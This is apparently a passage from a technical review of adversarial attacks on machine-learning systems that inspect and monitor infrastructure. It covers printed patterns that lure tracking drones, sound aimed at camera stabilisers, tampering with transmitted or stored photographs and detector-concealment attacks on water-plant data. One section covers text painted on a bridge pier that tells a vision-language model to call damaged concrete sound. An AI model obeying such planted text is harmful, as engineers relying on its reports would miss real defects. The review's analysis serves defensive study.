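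The strongest recent evidence that a printed pattern can work on flying drones comes from *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2026), which attacked drones doing a different task, automatically following a person. The operator selects the person in one frame, and a network finds that person in each later frame and draws a box around them. The drone turns to keep the box in the centre and moves forwards or backwards to keep it the same size. If the person walks away, the box shrinks and the drone follows.

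The pattern on the team's umbrella makes the network draw the box too small. The drone then flies closer to restore the box to its original size, although the person has not moved. It keeps approaching as long as the pattern keeps shrinking the box, until somebody can catch it with a net gun or it crashes into the umbrella. Unlike a patch that only has to fool a model in a single photograph, the pattern must keep working as the drone gets closer, so Xie and colleagues built this feedback into its design.

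The researchers chose an umbrella because it faces upwards and a person can carry it closed. They argue that earlier attacks on trackers would fail outdoors because a drone can barely see a sheet of printed paper from above, a television screen is awkward to carry, and a projector needs weak daylight and a flat surface nearby. These objections apply less to inspection. A bridge pier offers a flat surface, and a drone photographs it from close enough to record a sheet of paper in detail.

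The team first flew a drone it had built and printed umbrellas for the trackers it was running, so the attacker had white-box knowledge. Every time, the umbrellas drew the drone close enough for the attacker to capture it, crash it or attack its sensors. They were also meant to work in places and on people that the attacker had not filmed beforehand. The team then flew three commercial drones whose internals it did not know, the DJI Mini 4 Pro, the DJI Neo and the HoverAir X1, and demonstrated attacks that ended in a capture or a crash.

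The commercial flights weaken the assumption that a printed pattern will fail against a model the pattern's maker has never seen. In Uncrewed Systems' *Adversarial umbrella UAV attack*, Xie calls for security improvements in tracking systems "before wider deployment in critical infrastructure", and the magazine reports that the team told the manufacturers about the weakness. However, an inspection drone on a planned route does not steer by the size of a bounding box, so an adversarial pattern on a bridge would not draw it into the structure, though the pattern might cause a photograph to be misjudged.

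### Sound and the camera stabiliser

An attacker can use a camera's stabiliser to alter the picture without placing anything in the scene. Small motion sensors measure the camera's movement, and the stabiliser shifts the lens or corrects the image to cancel it. Each sensor contains a tiny mass whose displacement indicates motion. Sound near its natural frequency makes the mass vibrate, so the sensor registers motion even when the camera is still. The stabiliser then corrects for this false motion, which blurs the picture.

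In *Poltergeist*, Ji, Cheng and colleagues (2021) examined how such blur affects object detectors. They began by adding ordinary blur to street photographs in an image editor. One detector found a car in the sharp version of one photograph with a confidence of 0.997. Slight horizontal blur lowered this to 0.919, and with medium blur the detector found nothing. In another photograph, the detector found nothing until slight blur made it report a person with a confidence of 0.902.

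They then simulated the full attack on 400 street photographs and five detectors. The attacker could see the detectors' scores but not their internal workings, and had studied a camera of the same model as the target's. Attacks that hid objects succeeded in every case. Attacks that made a detector report an object that was not there succeeded in 70 to 98 per cent of attempts, depending on the detector and the set of photographs. When the attacker wanted a particular kind of object, such as a bus, the average success rate fell to between 17 and 46 per cent, because blur destroys detail far more easily than it creates a chosen shape.

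The road test used a car instead of a drone. The team drove through a city at 20 to 30 kilometres an hour with a Samsung phone filming the road and the speaker about 10 centimetres from the phone. For each scene, they first took a clear photograph and calculated the attack. On four kinds of road, the attack hid a chosen object in 98.3 per cent of 600 frames. It created a chosen object 43.7 per cent of the time on average, ranging from 17.1 per cent for a truck in a city lane to 75.7 per cent for a bus at a crossroads.

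The attack worked despite movement and changing outdoor scenes, and in the simulations weather and camera resolution made little difference to it. Distance may matter more, because a speaker 10 centimetres from a phone is very different from one on the ground aimed at a drone beside a bridge. Ji and colleagues also considered attackers who fix a speaker to the target or take over one already on board.

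Cracks are probably more exposed to this kind of attack than cars because they are thin. A crack two pixels wide keeps only a fifth of its contrast if blur across its width spreads it over ten pixels. Some inspection systems would reject such images anyway because they screen for image quality. Farahani and colleagues describe work by Gwon and colleagues, who use a classifier to remove blurred and degraded photographs before anyone analyses the bridge. An acoustic attack there would leave a gap in the coverage instead of a verdict of "non-crack", and the defect would remain hidden only if nobody noticed the gap and flew again.

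### From a blurred picture to a camera that turns away

On many drones, the camera hangs in a gimbal, a motorised mount that keeps it steady. In *Banshee*, Li, Brewington and colleagues (2026) used sound to disturb the gimbal's motion sensor, which made the motors turn the camera. They tried to swing the view so that a tracker following one person or vehicle would switch to another nearby.

They measured how the gimbals of two commercial drones responded to sound and reproduced those responses in a flight simulator. Across five trackers, the attack made the simulated drone switch to the wrong target in 75.0 per cent of trials and lose its target altogether in another 18.6 per cent. In simulated strong, gusty wind without an attack, one tracker lost its target in 75 per cent of trials but never switched to the other person or vehicle, whereas the attack reliably led trackers to a chosen place.

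Under attack, a drone following pedestrians from 20 metres switched to the wrong person much less often than one at 10 metres, but it lost its target more often. Recording 60 frames a second instead of 30 also made the attack less effective, because the view moved less between frames. Trackers with features meant to make them more robust did no better than simple ones, and they tended to keep following the wrong target once they had switched to it.

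The same experiments give a rare measurement of how much expectation over transformation adds. With the full method, attacks on two of the trackers succeeded 72.9 per cent of the time. The figure was 70.0 per cent without averaging over several possible movements of the targets, and 50.3 per cent without any optimisation. Averaging therefore added about three percentage points, less than the standard deviations of 4.5 and 9.1 points between runs for these trackers in the main experiment, though Li, Brewington and colleagues regard the gains from both averaging and optimisation as substantial. Their attack averaged over only three possible paths at a time, so the small gain does not show that averaging would matter as little for a printed pattern, which has to survive changes of angle and light.

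In physical tests against a commercial drone, the attack had an overall success rate of 95.5 per cent across bench and flight trials combined. On the bench, the team tried both a speaker that sent the sound through the air and a small transducer touching the gimbal. For the flight trials, the team fixed a sound-emitting device to the gimbal's housing, and the drone hovered at about five metres. To copy the flight test, an attacker would first need time alone with the drone, for instance by posing as a maintenance technician.

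A drone inspecting a bridge has no person to follow, so the harm would be photographs of the wrong place. The successful simulated attacks turned the camera by at most about 30 degrees on average. At five metres from a pier, that turn moves the centre of the picture by about 2.9 metres. A photograph 5,000 pixels wide covers between half a metre and a metre of concrete, so it would miss the intended spot entirely. The model could classify every tile correctly and the operator would still have no picture of that spot. Software that places each photograph on a plan of the bridge should reveal the gap, provided it matches the pictures themselves rather than relying on the angle the disturbed gimbal reports.

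### The radio link

An attacker who alters images on the radio link does not have to account for viewing angle or weather, because the camera has already recorded the scene. But the attacker must intercept the images, get past any encryption, alter the images and send them on. That requires control of a device between the drone and the workstation, or a weakness in the link itself.

*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Deep-Learning-Based Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (Marcello, 2025) summarises a 2022 study by Tian and colleagues that assumes this kind of access. Their attacker alters the camera's images as they travel over Wi-Fi and has white-box knowledge of the model that receives them. That model steers the drone, so the study doesn't measure how often an inspection model would miss defects. It is useful mainly for describing an attacker whom a utility would face only after two security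 failures, one that exposed the Wi-Fi link and one that exposed the model.

An attacker has little time to alter live video. At 30 frames a second, each frame allows 33 milliseconds, and the strong attacks described earlier calculate the gradient many times for one image. The attacker can avoid this calculation by adding the same universal perturbation to every frame, but it fits each frame less precisely. The attacker has far more time when the drone sends still photographs every second or two.

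Compression is the other limit. Common methods such as JPEG discard faint, fine detail first, because people hardly notice its absence. A perturbation of four brightness steps that varies from pixel to pixel consists largely of such detail, so part of it will disappear if the drone compresses the picture after the attacker has changed it. The bold shapes of a printed patch will lose much less.

An operator should not rely on compression to remove a perturbation, for two reasons. First, an attacker on the link usually receives the picture after the drone has compressed it. The attacker has to decompress the picture to change its pixels and then compress it again, and can check that the perturbation has survived before sending the picture on. Second, an attacker who must work before compression can treat it as one more transformation and average over several compression strengths, just as a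 patch designer averages over viewing angles. The operator would have to measure how much protection a particular link gives with its own settings.

The link matters less when the model runs on the drone. A change made in transit comes too late to affect which regions the detector chooses, although it can still affect a second model on the ground that examines what the drone has sent. Farahani and colleagues mention a power-line system by Rong and colleagues that transmits only the places where vegetation has grown past a set limit, together with their position. An attacker on that link could delete or forge the message, which would be a conventional attack on data that does not require fooling a model.

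### Stored photographs

Attackers have the most control when they alter stored files, because distance, angle and light do not limit them. Someone with access to the workstation or the cloud store can work on a perturbation for days, then alter all six or seven photographs that show the defect and leave the rest unchanged. If the model's weights are on the same machine, the intruder also gains white-box knowledge of the model.

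*TEE‑Protected Drone Inspection for Critical Infrastructure* describes a design for protecting inspection data from tampering. It uses a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of a processor that other software on the device cannot read or change. The paper divides the handling of inspection data into collection, transmission and processing, and considers a compromised drone or an insider who alters the data along the way. It works through attack scenarios to argue that its design would protect the data. These arguments concern access to the data, not how a defect-detection model would respond to a perturbed file.

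Ordinary processing can still weaken a perturbation. If a perturbation randomly brightens or darkens each pixel by four levels, and software shrinks the photograph by averaging each block of four pixels, the typical change falls to about two levels. A perturbation calculated for one division of the photograph into tiles may also work less well if the software divides it differently. An intruder who can see the software can design the perturbation to allow for both.

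But an intruder who can edit the photographs can also delete them or retouch the crack out, and one with wider access could change "crack" to "non-crack" in the inspection database. A subtle perturbation has an advantage over these simpler methods only when someone will look at the photograph and the attacker cannot change the recorded label.

In one realistic case, a contractor flies the drone and delivers the photographs to a utility that runs its own model. The contractor handles every file legitimately and may have a reason to make poor work look sound, but cannot see the utility's results. An engineer who checks a sample might notice retouching, but probably would not notice a perturbation of a few brightness steps. The contractor would have to prepare the attack on a substitute model without knowing whether it would also fool the utility's model. However, the contractor could alter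 the image files directly, so the pattern would not have to survive being photographed.

### Models that describe what they see

Vision-language models, which take an image and a question and answer in sentences, add another way to mislead an inspection. Farahani and colleagues adapted a small one to bridges by training it on 774 photographs. Before this training, the model described one picture with "The concrete is gray and the metal is black." Afterwards, it described the same picture as having a smooth finish with "no visible cracks or pitting". The second answer is more useful if it is true, but if it misses a defect, an engineer may find its confident wording more persuasive than a low score from a classifier.

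The training data are a weakness even without an attacker. Few public collections pair bridge photographs with expert descriptions, so the team had a larger model, GPT-4o, write the descriptions. Any errors in them could pass into the smaller model. Farahani and colleagues warn that vision-language models may produce invented or inconsistent descriptions that software cannot easily check, and they list human verification as one possible remedy.

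An attacker can perturb the pixels of an image to mislead a vision-language model, since the model contains a neural network for vision and has gradients like any other. A newer concern is that a model able to read text in a photograph receives that text alongside the operator's question and may not keep the two apart. Someone could paint a sentence on a pier that tells the model to describe the concrete as sound. If the model treated the sentence as an instruction, the attack would succeed without gradients or knowledge of the weights. Lettering large enough for the camera to read is also less affected by changes of angle and light than a fine pattern is.

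A human reviewer would easily notice such a sentence, so it is mainly a threat to photographs that nobody reviews. Smaller or less obvious text might go unnoticed among the asset numbers, warning signs and graffiti already on bridges and poles. Each inspection model would need to be tested to see whether it follows such text. A network with 256 million parameters, like the one adapted to bridges, may be less likely to follow instructions than a large general model because it is less able to. Farahani and colleagues measured the quality, speed and energy use of its descriptions, and good results on those measures do not mean it is safe against text in the scene.

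In the proposed arrangement, a fast detector chooses the images for this slower model, so a false-alarm attack on the detector also gives the slower model more work during the flight. On drone-class hardware, the slower model took nearly 14 minutes to describe all 300 frames of a ten-second video, while the detector took about 42 seconds to process them. The reference drone can fly for 24 minutes. If it hovered while waiting for the descriptions, a pattern that repeatedly triggered the detector could use up most of a flight without hiding anything.

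Farahani and colleagues expect future inspection drones to choose their own viewpoints, hovering times and priorities based on the model's observations and uncertainty. That would make them more like the tracking drones in the umbrella experiment, where each wrong answer changed the next picture. When a drone flies a fixed route, somebody can later examine the photographs the model got wrong. A drone that plans its route from the model's answers might move on after the first "no visible cracks" and never take the other photographs.

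## Attacks on models that read vibration, process and radio signals

Many models that monitor infrastructure read measurements from level gauges, flow meters, accelerometers and antennas rather than images. An attacker who can change those measurements can hide a fault or raise a false alarm, just as with images, but the measurements constrain one another far more than pixels do. When a pump starts, the flow in its pipe rises and the tank it draws from begins to empty. If the attacker alters only the flow reading, it will not match the tank level.

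### How a detector turns reconstruction error into an alarm

Many anomaly detectors for process data are built around an autoencoder, a neural network that takes in a set of readings and tries to reproduce it. Developers train it only on data from normal operation, so it reproduces normal combinations of readings closely and unfamiliar ones poorly. The gap between a reading and the network's version of it is the reconstruction error. The detector squares the error for each of the n sensors, takes the average and raises an alarm if the result exceeds a threshold θ:

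(e₁² + e₂² + … + eₙ²) / n > θ

Suppose a pumping station has five sensors and the alarm threshold θ is 0.04. A valve sticks, and the errors are 0.5, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0. Their squares sum to 0.31, so the mean is 0.062 and the alarm sounds. An attacker then changes the first reading so that its error falls to 0.3. If the network's other predictions stay fixed, the mean drops to 0.03 and the alarm stays silent, although the valve is still stuck. Any error below about 0.37 on the first sensor would have kept the alarm silent, so the altered reading did not have to match the network's prediction.

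The other predictions may change, because the network calculates each one from all the readings. The altered first reading might move the prediction for the second sensor further from its true value and raise that error from 0.2 to 0.4. The mean would then be 0.054, and the alarm would sound anyway.

An attacker doesn't need such care to cause a false alarm. If every error at a healthy station is 0.1, pushing just one of them above 0.4 is enough.

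Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, attacked a detector of this kind. Its designers had set the threshold so that 99.5 per cent of the errors on normal training data fell below it. One normal time step in 200 would still exceed the threshold, so the detector averages the error over several recent steps before deciding whether to raise an alarm. In one example, mean errors of 0.062, 0.03 and 0.01 in three successive steps average 0.034 and raise no alarm. The averaging reduces false alarms, but it also means that an attacker can occasionally cause a high error in one step without being detected.

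### Why process data differ from images

In a plant, the number of sensors an attacker can reach often matters more than the size of each change. Researchers call a limit on that number an L0 budget. Pumping stations may be kilometres from the reservoirs they fill, each with its own controller, so an attacker who breaks into one station may control only the readings that pass through it. The attacker can replace those readings with any value in the sensor's normal range.

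The attacker also has to forge readings in real time, because the detector receives new ones every second or every few minutes and nobody knows them in advance. Someone forging a photograph, by contrast, can spend days on it. Trial and error is risky because each failed attempt may set off the alarm. Some values, such as whether a pump is on or off, cannot change gradually, and readings must be consistent with one another. A pump that is off, for example, cannot have a speed above zero.

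Industrial protocols typically lack authentication, so a device on the network can send false readings that the receiving system will accept. An attacker on the same network can also learn what normal operation looks like just by listening to traffic.

An attacker who inserts a false reading between a sensor and its controller can change how the plant runs. If the attacker inserts it between the controller and the supervisory system instead, it misleads only the detector and the operators, while the controller continues to act on the true value.

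Most of the experiments below use data from three water systems. SWaT (Secure Water Treatment) is a working, room-sized treatment plant at the Singapore University of Technology and Design that purifies about five gallons a minute in six stages. Its data set contains readings from 51 sensors and actuators, taken every second for 11 days. Researchers attacked the plant 36 times during the last four days. WADI (Water Distribution), at the same university, is a small supply network with reservoirs and consumer tanks. Its data cover 14 normal days and two more days with 15 attacks. BATADAL, made for a competition held in 2016 and 2017, is a simulation of a town's water network. Its data cover 43 variables and include a year of normal operation and 14 attacks.

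The recorded attacks disturb the physical process, for instance by making a tank overflow. In the experiments, researchers then alter the readings to keep a detector from flagging the disturbance.

### Concealment in two water networks

Erba's team call this a concealment attack. In this type of hiding attack, the attacker has usually caused the fault, for example by sending a malicious command to a valve. The team assumed an attacker positioned between the controllers and the supervisory system, and compared three methods.

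In the simplest method, replay, the attacker sends readings recorded at the same hour on an earlier, normal day. A white-box attacker searches for replacement values that bring the detector's reconstruction error below the threshold. A black-box attacker, who knows only the general type of detector, trains a separate autoencoder on normal traffic and passes the live readings through it to make them look more normal.

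Without concealment, the detector's recall was 0.60 on BATADAL and 0.68 on WADI. When the attacker controlled every sensor, replay cut it to 0 and 0.07. The white-box method cut it to 0.14 and 0.07, and the black-box method to 0.14 and 0.31.

Replay often made attacks easier to detect when the attacker controlled only some of the sensors. The detector's recall rose to 0.94 with 25 of BATADAL's 43 variables replayed, and to 0.89 with 30 of WADI's 82. The replayed readings came from a different day than the rest, and this contradiction was easier to detect than the original attack. The other two methods avoided most of this problem because they adjusted the readings to fit the patterns a detector treats as normal.

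In the paper's best-known result, a white-box attacker who altered four of the 82 WADI sensors reduced recall from 0.68 to 0.12. The team chose the sensors for each attack by checking which ones the unrestricted method changed most often, so this is close to the best an attacker could achieve. A more realistic test gave the attacker only the sensors connected to one controller. On WADI, the white-box attack again reduced recall to 0.12, while the black-box attack reduced it to 0.36, or to 0.45 if the attacker also could not read data from the rest of the plant. On BATADAL, both attacks reduced recall to 0.34, but replay did almost as well, at 0.36. A simple method can therefore be enough if the compromised controller handles the right group of sensors.

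The black-box attacker needed little data. With a tenth of the normal recordings, it reduced recall to about 0.25 on both data sets. However, the researchers drew that tenth at random from the whole period, whereas someone who listened to a real network for five weeks in summer would learn nothing about winter demand.

Keeping the detector's design secret gave little protection. The black-box method also worked unchanged on BATADAL against two detectors built from different kinds of neural network. As when attacks transfer between image classifiers, the models had learned from similar data, here from the same water network.

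These recall figures count time steps, so they do not show how many attacks the detector caught. If a physical attack lasts 22 minutes and the detector checks the readings every second, a recall of 0.12 would still mean nearly 160 seconds of alarm, and an operator might need only one of them. The same average recall could also result from the detector catching a few attacks throughout and missing the others entirely.

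A live test on the WADI plant provides clearer evidence. The researchers trained the detector on 15 hours of data from 62 sensors, sampled every 10 seconds, and then manipulated the plant in five ways. The detector caught four of the five manipulations when they were not concealed, but none when the attacker concealed them with either the white-box or the black-box method. The black-box method took about five milliseconds per set of readings, which was fast enough for a live attack. But the attacker controlled all the sensors, and the researchers simulated the interception instead of breaking into the network, so the test does not show how hard it would be to gain that access.

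### Detectors that accept impossible signals

Erba and Tippenhauer (2020), in *No Need to Know Physics*, tested whether an attacker needs to imitate the plant to evade detection. They attacked four detectors published at leading security conferences, none of them a deep neural network. In one attack, they replaced each reading with its long-run average, which turned the signal into a flat line. In another, they sent random values with the right average and spread, and in a third they replayed earlier readings. The attacker could prepare all three in advance without a physical model of the plant. The table gives each detector's recall when the attacker controls every reading it uses.

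| What the detector checks | Data | No concealment | Flat line | Random values | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tank level against its usual pattern | SWaT | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Rules extracted from 43 variables | BATADAL | 0.47 | 0.00 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| One pressure reading against its own past | BATADAL | 0.28 | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.00 |
| Three readings, each at two moments | SWaT simulator | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

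A flat line defeated three of the four, although a person could recognise it as false on a chart. An adversarial photograph, by contrast, looks normal to a person.

The rule-based detector shows how this can happen, because many of its rules describe events, such as what a level should do after a pump starts. Flat readings contain no events, so the detector has nothing to check. Random values did trigger rules at first, because pump and valve states changed erratically. But when Erba and Tippenhauer gave those devices constant states or states that do not exist, recall fell to 0.05, since no rule covered a pump that was neither on nor off. An attacker who controlled only four of the 43 variables could also reduce the detector's recall to 0.01 with flat or replayed readings.

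The detector that resisted the attacks compares three readings with one another and with their values 100 time steps later. To find out why it resisted, Erba and Tippenhauer removed parts of it and retrained it. Without the comparison over time, holding each sensor's reading at its median reduced the detector's recall to zero. When the detector read only one sensor, at both times, all the attacks succeeded, so it needed both kinds of comparison. A version trained only on normal data, without examples of attacks, resisted equally well.

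The code for two of the detectors was not public, so Erba and Tippenhauer rebuilt both. They came close to the rule-based detector's published performance on BATADAL but could not reproduce it on SWaT or WADI. The original versions might have done better. The detector that resisted had only three simulated sensors to check, and replaying two of them still reduced its recall to 0.77. It was also not tested against a white-box attacker who designs readings around its weaknesses, so its perfect score does not show that it would survive an adaptive attack.

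### Small errors, false alarms and fixed rules

Jia, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks and Mitigation for Anomaly Detectors of Cyber-Physical Systems*, tested a white-box attack by an insider positioned between the sensors and the controllers. Their detector predicts the plant's next state from recent readings and adds up the prediction errors over time, so a small but persistent deviation can eventually raise an alarm. The attacker uses the gradient to make the detector miss abnormal states and raise alarms for normal ones.

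Changing every SWaT sensor reading by 1 per cent reduced recall from 0.86 to 0.53 and precision from 0.96 to 0.62. On WADI, the attack mainly caused false alarms, reducing precision from 0.62 to 0.43 but recall only from 0.70 to 0.65.

A larger attack on SWaT changed sensor readings by 10 per cent and also altered the reported states of pumps and valves. The detector's accuracy fell from 89.4 to 28.8 per cent. It still caught most attacks, with a recall of 0.84, but its precision fell to 0.12, so about seven in eight alarms were false. An operator would have struggled to pick out the real ones.

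Many plants also have fixed rules in their controllers. One SWaT rule requires an inlet valve to be open 12 seconds after a tank falls to a set level. These rules caught 88 per cent of the altered inputs, mostly because the reported pump and valve states were inconsistent. Jia and colleagues then let the attacker search for combinations of states that would pass. The attacker could not see the rules but could learn whether an input broke one. Under this attack, the detector's accuracy was 39.6 per cent, with a recall of 0.76 and a precision of 0.14. The attacker could evade the rules and still flood the operator with false alarms, but could not reliably hide an attack.

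Another weakness is that Jia and colleagues judged whether the plant was really under attack by checking whether readings had left their permitted range. A 10 per cent change can itself push a reading out of range, so in some cases changing the input also changes the correct answer. The 1 per cent test on SWaT is cleaner evidence that an attack can be hidden. The team did not test whether an attacker could use the deception to damage the plant.

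Later work on other models and data has found much the same. Moradpoor, Abah and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on Supervised Energy-Based Anomaly Detection in Clean Water Systems*, used a simulated chlorination plant whose data include the voltage and current of two pumps. They found that some models resisted the attacks better than others, but an attacker could still evade detection. Two of their four attacks flip labels in the training data, which is poisoning, so only the other two test evasion. The paper also describes an earlier study in which attackers raised SWaT's false alarms by up to 80 per cent.

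Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems*, report that a model trained on generated adversarial samples detected attacks on SWaT with 95 per cent accuracy. This figure overstates the model's ability to detect attacks, because the test data contained 396,019 normal records and only 53,900 attack records. A model that never raised an alarm would score 88 per cent, and one of their three models never raised one. The best model detected 34,060 attack records, or 63 per cent, with no false alarms.

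Mustafa and colleagues generated the training samples by perturbing the same attack records they used for testing, so their result provides little evidence about new kinds of attack, even though they call the test attacks unseen. They also claim that adversarial samples sharply reduce detection but give no figures for a detector before and after such an attack, so their study is better evidence on how to train a detector than on how easily someone can evade one.

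### False data injection in power grids

Power engineers study a closely related problem that doesn't involve neural networks. In state estimation, a grid's control centre receives more measurements than it needs and calculates the grid state that best fits them. If some measurements lie too far from the best fit, the software treats them as bad data. In a false data injection attack, someone changes several measurements together so that they are consistent with a false state. Liu, Ning and Reiter describe the method in *False data injection attacks against state estimation in electric power grids* (2011).

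Suppose two lines leave a substation carrying 30 and 20 megawatts, and a third meter measures the total, 50. If an attacker raises only the first reading to 40, the two line readings add up to 60 and contradict the total. The best fit spreads the discrepancy evenly, leaving each reading 3.3 megawatts from its fitted value. If the attacker also raises the total to 60, all three readings agree, and the control centre overestimates the power on the first line by a third.

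In general, engineers write the measurements as

z = Hx + e

where x is the state of the grid, H describes how each measurement depends on that state, and e is measurement error. The test for bad data looks at the residual, the gap between z and the values that the estimated state would produce. An attacker who adds Hc to the measurements shifts the estimated state by c and leaves the residual exactly as it was. In the example, c adds 10 megawatts to the first line, so Hc adds 10 to the first meter and 10 to the total.

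The residual serves the same purpose here as reconstruction error does in a water plant, and in both cases the attacker must keep related readings consistent. The grid attacker has a formula that guarantees success if the linear equation holds, but in a real grid it holds only approximately. The attacker must also know H, which requires knowing the grid's layout, and must control every meter that the change affects. The black-box attacker in the water experiments had no formula and learned the relations from recorded data. Such data is easier to obtain, but the learned relations are only approximate, which may be why some alarms still sounded.

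Under a strict definition, false data injection against an ordinary state estimator is not an adversarial input, because the estimator is not a trained model. Adversarial inputs become possible when a utility adds a trained model to recognise injected data. Moradpoor and colleagues cite a study that attacked such a model, a small neural network, and greatly reduced its accuracy. With such a model in place, an intruder would need readings that both satisfy the estimator's equations and deceive the network. Jia's insider similarly had to satisfy the fixed rules and deceive the detector.

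### Vibration sensors on structures

Structural health monitoring uses sensors on a bridge or building to look for damage between inspections. Many systems measure vibration, because damage usually makes a structure less stiff, which lowers the frequencies at which it naturally vibrates. In the simplest case, frequency is proportional to the square root of stiffness, so a 4 per cent loss of stiffness lowers a 10-hertz vibration to about 9.8 hertz. A trained model can combine many such small changes to classify the structure as damaged or undamaged.

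A ten-second vibration record with 200 readings a second gives an attacker 2,000 values to change. Tiny coordinated changes to these values can add up to a large effect on the model's output, just as they do across the pixels of an image given to a crack detector.

Yang, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing robustness of data-driven SHM models*, explain why such a change may go unnoticed. Sensors on a structure always pick up some noise from their surroundings and their own electronics, and engineers expect it. An attacker can keep the perturbation within the normal noise level. People also find it harder to spot something odd in a jagged vibration trace than in a photograph of concrete.

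Yang and colleagues argue that the usual limits on pixel changes are a poor measure of stealth here, and that a stealthy attack must preserve the features an engineer would examine. If engineers judge the raw trace by eye, the attack must preserve its visible shape. If they calculate a frequency response function, which gives the strength of the structure's response at each frequency, the attack must keep the function's peaks and valleys in place. Such an attack fools the model but leaves the evidence of damage in the data, so an engineer who checks the frequencies separately could still find it.

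If a model distinguishes several kinds of damage, an attacker needs a targeted attack to make it output "undamaged". Yang and colleagues note that targeted attacks require larger perturbations than untargeted ones.

Yang and colleagues credit earlier work by Max Champneys, David Mascareñas and others with showing that these models are seriously vulnerable, but describe robustness to adversarial inputs as largely unexplored in structural monitoring. They propose a training method that uses "circle loss", a measure that draws examples of the same condition together inside the network and pushes different conditions apart.

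The most direct way to add the perturbation to the signal is to break into the data logger or its network connection and alter the readings. Shaking the bridge would be far more difficult, because the attacker would have to move a massive structure precisely while traffic and wind were also moving it. Sound could in principle disturb some accelerometers, as it does the motion sensors in a drone's camera stabiliser. But it is much easier to make the readings useless than to make a damaged bridge appear undamaged.

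### Radio signals from drones

Operators of power stations and other sensitive sites also use radio receivers to detect other people's drones. The receiver picks up the signals between a drone and its pilot, which a model is trained to distinguish from Wi-Fi and other traffic. In one common design, software turns the signal into a spectrogram, a picture of its strength at each frequency over time, and an image model checks it for the pattern of a drone. An attacker can use a hiding attack to let a drone approach unreported, or a false-alarm attack to make guards look for one that is not there.

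A spectrogram is an image, so researchers can perturb it with the same gradient methods they use on photographs. The result may have little practical meaning, because a spectrogram usually omits the signal's phase (the position of each wave in its cycle) and some altered spectrograms match no radio signal that anyone could transmit. Perturbing the received waveform is more realistic, but an experiment that does this by editing a stored recording still assumes that the attacker has access to the receiver.

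An attacker outside the site has to transmit a signal that combines with the drone's in the air. The two signals arrive with different delays and strengths, and reflections from buildings distort both. A perturbation that depends on exact timing would probably fail, so the attacker needs one that works across many delays, much as a printed patch has to work from many angles. The extra transmission may also attract attention, since the receiver is meant to detect unfamiliar signals.

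Distance complicates comparisons between tests. Engineers state the size of a radio perturbation as its power relative to the drone's signal. In open space, received power falls with the square of distance, so if the attacker's transmitter is ten times as far from the receiver as the drone is, its signal arrives a hundredth as strong as it would from the drone's position. An attack that works at one relative power in the laboratory may therefore fail when the drone moves closer to the receiver.

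Causing a false alarm takes less precision. Someone can record a real drone's transmission and play it back near the site, and the model would correctly recognise the signal even though no drone is present. This is ordinary spoofing, and a model that resists every small perturbation would still raise the alarm. A site with a camera or radar as well could check whether anything is in the air.

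## What missed defects and false alarms do to operations

The experiments described so far measure how often a model is wrong. The harm to an operator also depends on how many photographs show the same defect, how many alarms staff have time to check, and whether anything else would catch the error.

### An invented survey

Suppose a drone takes 20,000 photographs of a large bridge with 100 defects. Each defect appears in four frames and no frame shows two, so 400 frames show a defect and 19,600 are clean. The model flags 90 per cent of the frames that show a defect and 1 per cent of the clean ones. That makes 360 correct alarms and 196 false ones, so 65 per cent of the 556 alarms are real. An inspector who spends two minutes on each alarm needs about 19 hours to review them all.

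The inspector needs to see each defect in only one frame. If the model finds a defect in a share p of the frames that show it, and its errors in different frames are independent, then

defects missed in every frame = 100 × (1 − p)⁴

With p at 0.9, this is 0.01, so the survey would almost certainly catch every defect. But if the model always succeeds or fails on all four frames together, the three extra frames don't help, and the number missed is 100 × (1 − p), or 10.

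Suppose a hiding attack cuts detection to 30 per cent of frames, or a false-alarm attack makes the model flag 10 per cent of clean frames. Both figures are illustrative assumptions.

| | No attack | Hiding attack | False-alarm attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct alarms | 360 | 120 | 360 |
| False alarms | 196 | 196 | 1,960 |
| All alarms | 556 | 316 | 2,320 |
| Share that are real | 65% | 38% | 16% |
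| Hours of review | 19 | 11 | 77 |
| Defects missed, independent errors | 0.01 | 24 | 0.01 |
| Defects missed, frames fail together | 10 | 70 | 10 |

The hiding attack reduces the number of alarms the inspector has to check from 556 to 316. A bridge in better condition would also produce fewer alarms, so only someone who knew roughly how many to expect would find the number suspicious.

### Why a fixed pattern makes errors go together

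Attacks that leave the model finding defects in an average of 30 per cent of their frames can hide very different numbers of defects. If the pattern is equally unreliable beside all 100 defects, and chance decides which frames it spoils, the survey misses 24. If the pattern works every time beside 70 defects and never beside the other 30, the survey misses 70. In an intermediate case, the model finds half of the defects in 50 per cent of their frames and the other half in 10 per cent, and the survey misses 36.

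A pattern fixed in the scene pushes the result towards 70 because the drone takes the four frames within a short time, with one camera, from similar distances and in nearly the same light, and one model processes them all. If the pattern is well printed and hangs at a good angle in one frame, it will in the next too, whereas a patch of glare may have gone. A pattern designed to work from many views makes the model even more likely to fail on all four frames.

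Extra overlap therefore protects an operator much better against chance errors than against an attacker. With eight frames per defect, the independent attack would hide 6 defects, while the attack that makes all frames fail together would hide 70. Ordinary errors can also occur together, since a hairline crack under a stain is hard to see in every frame, so the figure of 0.01 is optimistic even without an attack. Operators need test reports to give the share of defects that the model missed in every frame, because it can't be calculated from the average success rate per frame.

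### When alarms exceed the time to check them

If staff check all 2,320 alarms, the false-alarm attack hides no defects, because the attacker alters no pictures of defects and the model still flags the same 360 frames. If staff have only the 19 hours they planned for and pick alarms at random, they will check 24 per cent of them. Assuming independent errors, they would then miss about 38 defects, more than the 24 that the hiding attack conceals.

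In a real survey with no attacker involved, a far lower share of alarms were correct. Bartczak, Bassier and Vergauwen describe a drone inspection of a 130-metre concrete bridge near Ghent in *Evaluation of a UAS-based Bridge Inspection Framework with Automated Damage Candidate Suggestion*. They set a low alarm threshold to miss as little damage as possible, and the model drew 16,822 boxes on 1,282 photographs of the underside. Concrete joints, dirt and spider webs often triggered false alarms. Software discarded boxes that fell on the road, the ground or other irrelevant places and merged remaining boxes within 30 centimetres of one another, which left 1,813 candidates. Human reviewers kept 66 of these, less than 4 per cent.

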